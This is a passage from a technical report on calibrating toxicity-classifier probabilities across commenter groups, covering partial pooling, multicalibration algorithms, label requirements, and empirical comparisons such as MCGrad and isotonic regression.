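The most direct correction is to build a separate map for each group. Each map keeps the pooled map's bins but uses only that group's labelled comments to calculate the rate in each bin. In the two-group example, the fourth bin's rate of 0.45 becomes 0.40 for group A and 0.65 for group B.

The price is labels. Call one group in one bin a cell. To estimate a cell's rate r to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the site needs about

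1.96² × r(1 − r) / 0.05²

labels. This is largest at r = 0.5, where it comes to 384. Eight groups and five bins make 40 cells, so the site needs up to about 15,400 labels, compared with 1,000 for the original map. If each group's rates resemble those of the pooled map, about 8,500 are enough, because rates near 0 or 1 take fewer labels. Even then, about two of the 40 rates will be off by more than 0.05 by chance. Keeping all 40 within 0.05 at once takes up to about 41,700 labels.

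These numbers apply only if the site knows each comment's group before labeling it. If the site labels comments at random and a group writes 2% of the comments in a bin, it has to label about 19,200 of them to get 384 from that group.

A site that only needs each group's prevalence can use far fewer labels, because sampling errors in the five bins partly cancel. If the bins hold equal shares of a group and have rates like those in the pooled map, about 210 labels are enough to estimate the group's prevalence to within 0.05, or about 1,700 for eight groups.

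A group-specific rate can also be worth using long before it is precise. Its expected squared error is lower than the pooled rate's once its standard error is smaller than the gap between the group's true rate and the pooled rate. That takes only six labels for group B's gap of 0.20 in the fourth bin, and about 100 for a gap of 0.05. However, the site doesn't know the gap in advance.

### Partial pooling

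Partial pooling is a compromise between the two maps. It treats the pooled rate as if it came from m extra labelled comments in the cell:

(K + m × pooled rate) / (N + m),

where N is the number of labels in the cell and K the number of toxic comments among them. This is the m-estimation from the start of the report, except that it pulls a rate towards the pooled rate of the same bin instead of the overall prevalence. With m = 40, group B's rate in the fourth bin becomes (26 + 18)/80, or 0.55, and group A's becomes (64 + 18)/200, or 0.41. If group B had 400 labels in the cell and the same share were toxic, its rate would be 0.63. The pooled rate matters less as the group's own labels accumulate.

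The best m is r(1 − r)/τ², where τ is the typical difference between a group's true rate and the pooled rate. An m of 40 suits typical differences of about 0.08, while differences of 0.03 call for an m of about 275 and differences of 0.20 for about 6. The site can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the observed group rates and subtracting the variance expected from sampling error, though eight groups give only a rough estimate.

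Partial pooling lowers the average error across groups, but it can do worse for an unusual group. If τ is 0.08 and every group has 40 labels in a bin, the pooled rate and the group's own rate both have a typical error of about 0.08, while the compromise between them has 0.056. Group B's true gap, however, is 0.20, much larger than m = 40 allows for, and the compromise corrects only half of it. Partial pooling pulls small groups hardest toward the pooled rate, and their rates can also differ from it the most.

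An alternative is to assume that a group's rates all differ from the pooled ones in the same way. If the groups differ only in prevalence, as in the earlier example, multiplying the pooled odds by about 2.25 gives all five of group B's rates. The site then has to estimate one number for the group instead of five, and every labelled comment helps. With 40 labels in each bin, the methods compare as follows for group B's fourth bin, where the true rate is 0.65. (The table ignores sampling error in the pooled rates.)

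| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled map | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Partial pooling, m = 40 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Group B's own rate | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One factor for all bins | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The single factor works best here because the example was built to suit it. It would fail for a group whose scores are less informative, because the pooled map's errors at low and high scores would then have opposite signs. Correcting such a group's scores requires a second number that stretches or compresses the log-odds, which amounts to Platt scaling within the group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports that removing information about sex from the US income classifier lowered the recalibration slope for the group with the lower prevalence from 0.96 to 0.06. That left the group's predictions almost meaningless,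 and no single factor could have corrected them.

### When the group is unknown or off limits

A group-specific map works fully only if the site knows the group behind every new comment it scores. If the site guesses, the correction shrinks. With guesses that are wrong for one in five commenters, as before, the fourth bin's measured rates are 0.53 and 0.41. Comments by group B would then get 0.50 on average, still 0.15 too low. The separate maps would remove only about a quarter of the original error, although each would look calibrated for the guessed group it was built on.

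Better guesses of group membership help, but a low calibration error is not enough. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) estimates the race of Florida voters from their names. The ECE was 0.16 for probabilities from GPT-4o, 0.10 for the surname-and-neighbourhood method BISG, and 0.03 for a simple classifier trained on labels from a language model. However, the paper warns that intervals based on this classifier leave out its systematic errors. Pipal and colleagues also found that better predictions of race can give worse estimates of group differences.

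The law may also be an obstacle. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) notes that treating groups differently on the basis of sensitive attributes can be illegal in some contexts. A site does this when it gives two identical comments different probabilities because of who wrote them. Using group-specific rates only to estimate prevalence is a weaker kind of special treatment because it changes no decision about any individual comment, but the site still has to record people's groups.

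If a feature such as whether the text is a joke or a polite insult explains the difference between groups, the site can use separate rates for that feature instead. But it first has to find the features that matter.

### Multicalibration

Separate maps are also awkward when groups overlap. A comment can be in group B, about politics and written by a young person, and each of these groups may have a different rate for the comment's bin. The site could build a map for every combination, but eight yes-or-no characteristics make 256 combinations. With five bins per map and 384 labels per bin, that takes about 490,000 labels.

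Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration for this situation. It asks for one set of predictions that is approximately calibrated in every group of a chosen collection at once. For every group S in the collection and every prediction v, it requires

|E[Y | h(X) = v, X in S] − v| ≤ α,

where α is the tolerance. The definition lets up to a fraction α of each group be exempt, since some predictions will be too rare within a group to check.

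How strict this requirement is depends on the collection of groups. If it contains only group B, the site can meet the requirement by predicting the group's prevalence for every member. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which everyone in one half of a group is certain to have label 1 and everyone in the other half label 0. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated for the group, but adding either half to the collection rules this prediction out. They therefore have in mind very large collections, such as every group that a combination of four attributes can define.

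Other papers use "multicalibration" for weaker guarantees. Detommaso and colleagues require the average squared gap within a group to be below α divided by the group's share of the population. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be about 0.03 for the whole population but 0.14 for a group that makes up 5% of it. Without the definition, readers can learn little about a small group from a claim that a model is multicalibrated.

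### The algorithm and why it stops

The original algorithm corrects one cell at a time:

1. Start with any predictions, such as those of the pooled map.
2. For each group, sort its items into bins by their current prediction, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of items whose label is 1.
3. If a large enough cell has a gap above the tolerance, add the gap to every prediction in that cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
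4. Repeat until no such cell is left.

Take the 200 comments in the fourth bin again and suppose that half of each group's comments are about politics:

| | Comments | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, politics | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Group B, other topics | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Group A, politics | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Group A, other topics | 80 | 24 | 0.30 |

The site lists three groups: all comments, comments by group B and comments about politics. It tolerates gaps of up to 0.05 and always corrects the largest gap. All predictions start at 0.45.

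| Cell | Comments | Share toxic | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, predicted 0.45 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Politics, predicted 0.65 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Group B, predicted 0.65 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.50 |

The second correction makes the first inaccurate, because it removes the most toxic comments from group B's cell, and 0.65 is too high for the 20 that remain. The third correction fixes this. No listed cell then has a gap above 0.05, so the algorithm stops.

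The procedure must end, even though one correction can undo another, because each correction lowers the overall squared error. If δ is the average of label minus prediction in a cell, adding δ to every prediction there changes the cell's average squared error by −2δ² + δ² = −δ². If the cell holds a share β of all items, the overall squared error falls by βδ². In the example, the three corrections lower it by 0.008, 0.00225 and 0.00225. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so if every corrected cell has a gap of at least α and holds at least a share β of the items, there can be at most 1/(βα²) corrections.

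Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of corrections is at most of order 1/(α³λγ), where λ is the bin width and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. With α and λ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, this expression gives 200,000 corrections, a worst-case figure that is a poor guide to the number needed on typical data.

By the same argument, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Each correction lowers squared error, at least when the gaps are measured precisely, so the procedure leaves the classifier no worse. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can come within 6α of the squared error of the best predictor in any chosen set, a guarantee that equalizing error rates across groups does not provide.

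Measuring the gaps precisely is the hard part. After the first correction, the cells depend on the labels, so averages over the same labels can look better than they are. Drawing fresh labels for every correction would avoid this at great expense. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead add noise to the measured gaps and reveal a gap only when it is large, which limits how closely the predictions can fit individual labels. The number of labels they need is then of order

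log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Going from 20 groups to 400 only doubles the number of labels required, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. For 20 groups, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives about 85 million labels, ignoring constant factors. This guarantee covers the worst possible data and is useless for deciding how many labels to collect, so only experiments can show whether the method works with realistic numbers of labels.

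### When multicalibration helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, on nine datasets and ten kinds of model. (The poster for the paper lists about 40,000 experiments on eight datasets.) For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each at least 0.5% of the data, and measured the worst group's calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE. They compared the original multicalibration algorithm and a newer one with ordinary calibration methods, which don't use group information, and with no correction. They trained the uncorrected models on all the available data, so the comparison accounts for the labels that each correction takes away from training.

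On tabular data, neural networks gained nothing statistically significant from multicalibration. The table shows the error of the worst group on a survey of medical visits:

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
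| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

Models that were well calibrated overall were also fairly well calibrated by group, and the correction made them slightly worse. It improved the badly calibrated models, although isotonic regression could have given naive Bayes most of the same improvement.

The multicalibrated results are identical for all six models, including an accuracy of 83.5%, probably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and none for the classifier. The neural network had an accuracy of 86.4% before the correction. Only about 17% of the people in this dataset have label 1, so always predicting 0 would be right 83% of the time. The algorithm seems to have produced something close to a table of group averages, with a tolerable calibration error and hardly any sharpness.

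Results were better on text and images, where the original algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. One of these experiments resembles the news site's problem. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified toxic comments, and the groups included comments that mention Muslims or Black people. The worst group's error was 0.060 without correction, 0.043 with either multicalibration algorithm and 0.032 with isotonic regression. Accuracy hardly changed. The single pooled map from isotonic regression did better than the methods designed for groups, probably because most of the miscalibration was common to all groups.

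For a network that classified Amazon reviews, multicalibration cut the worst group's error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.078. But multicalibration also lowered accuracy by about two points. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary calibration first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. Ordinary calibration has no settings to tune, while a search over the settings of a multicalibration algorithm took an hour or two with 100,000 calibration items. Most of the settings the researchers tried did not beat the uncorrected model.

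They also tested whether the correction could use the classifier's own training data. On some datasets this worked about as well as using separate labels, but on credit-card defaults it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

These results depend on the maximum error across groups, which reflects noise as well as real error. In a dataset of 11,000 people, the smallest groups have very few test items, so part of the 0.08 that remains for the good models may be sampling error that no correction could remove. This noise makes a real benefit harder to see, so the tabular results are weaker evidence against multicalibration than they look.

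### Learning the groups from features

MCGrad, a newer method, does not need a list of groups. The user names features, such as age and country, and the method searches for the groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (*MCGRAD*, 2025) developed it at Meta because engineers there found it hard to list every group that mattered, and because the older algorithms slow down as the list grows.

The method uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. The current prediction is one of the features, so a tree can isolate a cell, in the sense above, such as "predicted between 0.6 and 0.85, by group B, about politics", and shift the log-odds there. This changes the comments' predictions, so the method repeats the procedure with the new predictions as input. The method took 20 to 35 rounds on some of the larger datasets.

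Two safeguards limit overfitting. The method sets aside some of the labels and stops adding rounds when the log loss on them no longer improves. If the first round makes it worse, the method keeps the original predictions. It also requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the items in a region to be at least 20, where p is each item's current prediction. That takes about 80 comments at a prediction of 0.45 and about 1,000 at a prediction of 0.02. A fixed minimum number of items would be too lenient where positives are rare.

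Tax and colleagues compared *MCGrad* with three other methods on 11 datasets, using logistic regression as the base model. They measured the largest calibration error in any group, divided by the error expected there by chance. When they searched a very large set of groups, *MCGrad* reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, *MCGrad* reduced it by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and the original algorithm by 36%. The original algorithm received that list, while *MCGrad* received only the features that define the groups.

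The reduction depended strongly on the amount of data, which the averages don't show. It was 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, but 4% on one of 30,000 and 3% on one of 11,000. The measure divides by chance error, which leaves more room for improvement in large datasets, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the small ones. Still, a site with 1,000 labels is unlikely to gain much. Logistic regression is also a weak starting point. Boosted trees can find patterns that it misses, and the 10% improvement in log loss suggests that *MCGrad* was partly acting as a better classifier.

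Meta has used the method on hundreds of live models. In 27 controlled tests against Platt scaling, it did significantly better in 24 and replaced the existing version. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues recorded results for 120 models and later for another 65:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
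| Median change in log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| Change in ECE at the 90th percentile | +8% | +26% |

The last row shows that the safeguards don't always work. *Beyond average* (Barlow and Titherington, 2026), an article from the university department of one of the developers, says the method is guaranteed not to harm the original model. It did no harm on the 11 benchmark datasets, but in the second period a tenth of Meta's models had an ECE at least 26% higher after the method was applied. Tax and colleagues looked into some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes by the engineers, such as using training and test data from different populations. A news site can make the same mistake, or its commenters can change after it collects the labels.

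All the figures in the table are for whole populations. They show that the method improves predictions at a large company with plenty of data, but not how much calibration improved for any group. Meta's *MCGrad* is a free software package, so other sites can measure the change in calibration for each group on their own data.

### Estimating prevalence in new populations

Multicalibration can also protect prevalence estimates against covariate shift. Let w(X) again be the weight of a kind of comment, or how many times as common it is in the new population. The error of the estimated prevalence is then the average of

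w(X) × (h(X) − Y)

over the calibration population. In the example of jokes and polite insults, the pooled map's errors for the two kinds stop cancelling when the weights change. If the predictions are calibrated separately for each kind, the average error is zero within each, and it stays zero whatever the weights are. The site gets the right answer for the sports pages without labelling any sports comments, and it never has to estimate the weights.

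*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves a general version of this result. It also reviews earlier comparisons in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as, and often better than, methods that reweight the calibration data for each new population. With multicalibration, a site with many subsets can correct its predictions once and then use them for every subset.

Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, use multicalibration to measure how common a category is in a population. Standard corrections assume that a classifier's error rates are the same in every population. In a simulation, their bias grew as the new population differed more from the original one, while a multicalibrated estimate stayed close to unbiased. The researchers then estimated employment in US states from census survey data, and used a language model to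 classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced bias in both cases. Several of the researchers also developed *MCGrad*, and the paper covers only two applications, but the result follows mathematically as long as its conditions hold.

The calibration data must cover the main features in which the new populations may differ. If the site has no labelled jokes, it can't learn how often jokes get the label, and its estimate for the sports pages will be wrong even if the predictions fit everything else well. Labels from one country could also miss topics or phrases common in another. The chance of the label given the features must also stay the same across populations. If readers of the sports pages judge the same joke more leniently, the site can detect this only with labels from the sports pages.

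### Overfitting and groups that nobody listed

Gaps that arise by chance do more harm in a correction than in an audit, because the site changes its map to fit them. Suppose the pooled map is exactly right and the site checks 100 groups in five bins, with 40 labels per cell and rates near 0.45. If it corrects every gap above two standard errors, or 0.16, it will make about 23 corrections, all of which will make the map worse. To keep the chance of any false correction to 5%, it has to ignore gaps below about 0.31, and it would then usually miss group B's real gap of 0.20. Only more labels per cell would let it avoid false corrections and still reliably find a gap of that size. A site with a few thousand labels is therefore better off correcting a short list of groups, using either partial pooling or one factor per group. Automatic searches suit sites with hundreds of thousands of labels.

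A short list of groups can miss errors. In the worked example, the algorithm stopped with a prediction of 0.45 for group A's comments on other topics, although only 30% of them are toxic. It didn't detect this error of 0.15 because neither "group A" nor "other topics" was on the list. These 80 comments shared a prediction with group A's political comments, and the average gap over all 160 was exactly 0.05. Adding the missing groups would fix this case, but no list covers every group.

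Methods that search features depend less on people anticipating which groups matter, but they can find only groups that the features describe. For text, the features can come from a language model's internal representation of it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this approach to language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. It proves that multicalibrating on the representation limits any bias that can be recovered from that representation. On five benchmarks, the method reduced known biases and made the models' judgments more accurate. A site could use the same approach to find kinds of comment that its classifier scores inaccurately, if it has enough labels to test the groups it finds.

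It can also be useful to group cases by how confident the person using the classifier is, rather than by demographics. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a person who combines a classifier's probability with their own judgement. Suppose that, among the comments a moderator is unsure about, 60% of those the map scores at 0.45 are toxic, but only 50% of those it scores at 0.75 are. The map can still be calibrated over all comments, but a moderator who sensibly treats a higher probability as stronger evidence of toxicity will make worse decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibrating separately for each level of the moderator's own confidence prevents this. The site would have to record that confidence before showing the map's probability.

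None of these corrections helps with labels that are biased against a group, a problem that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explicitly exclude.
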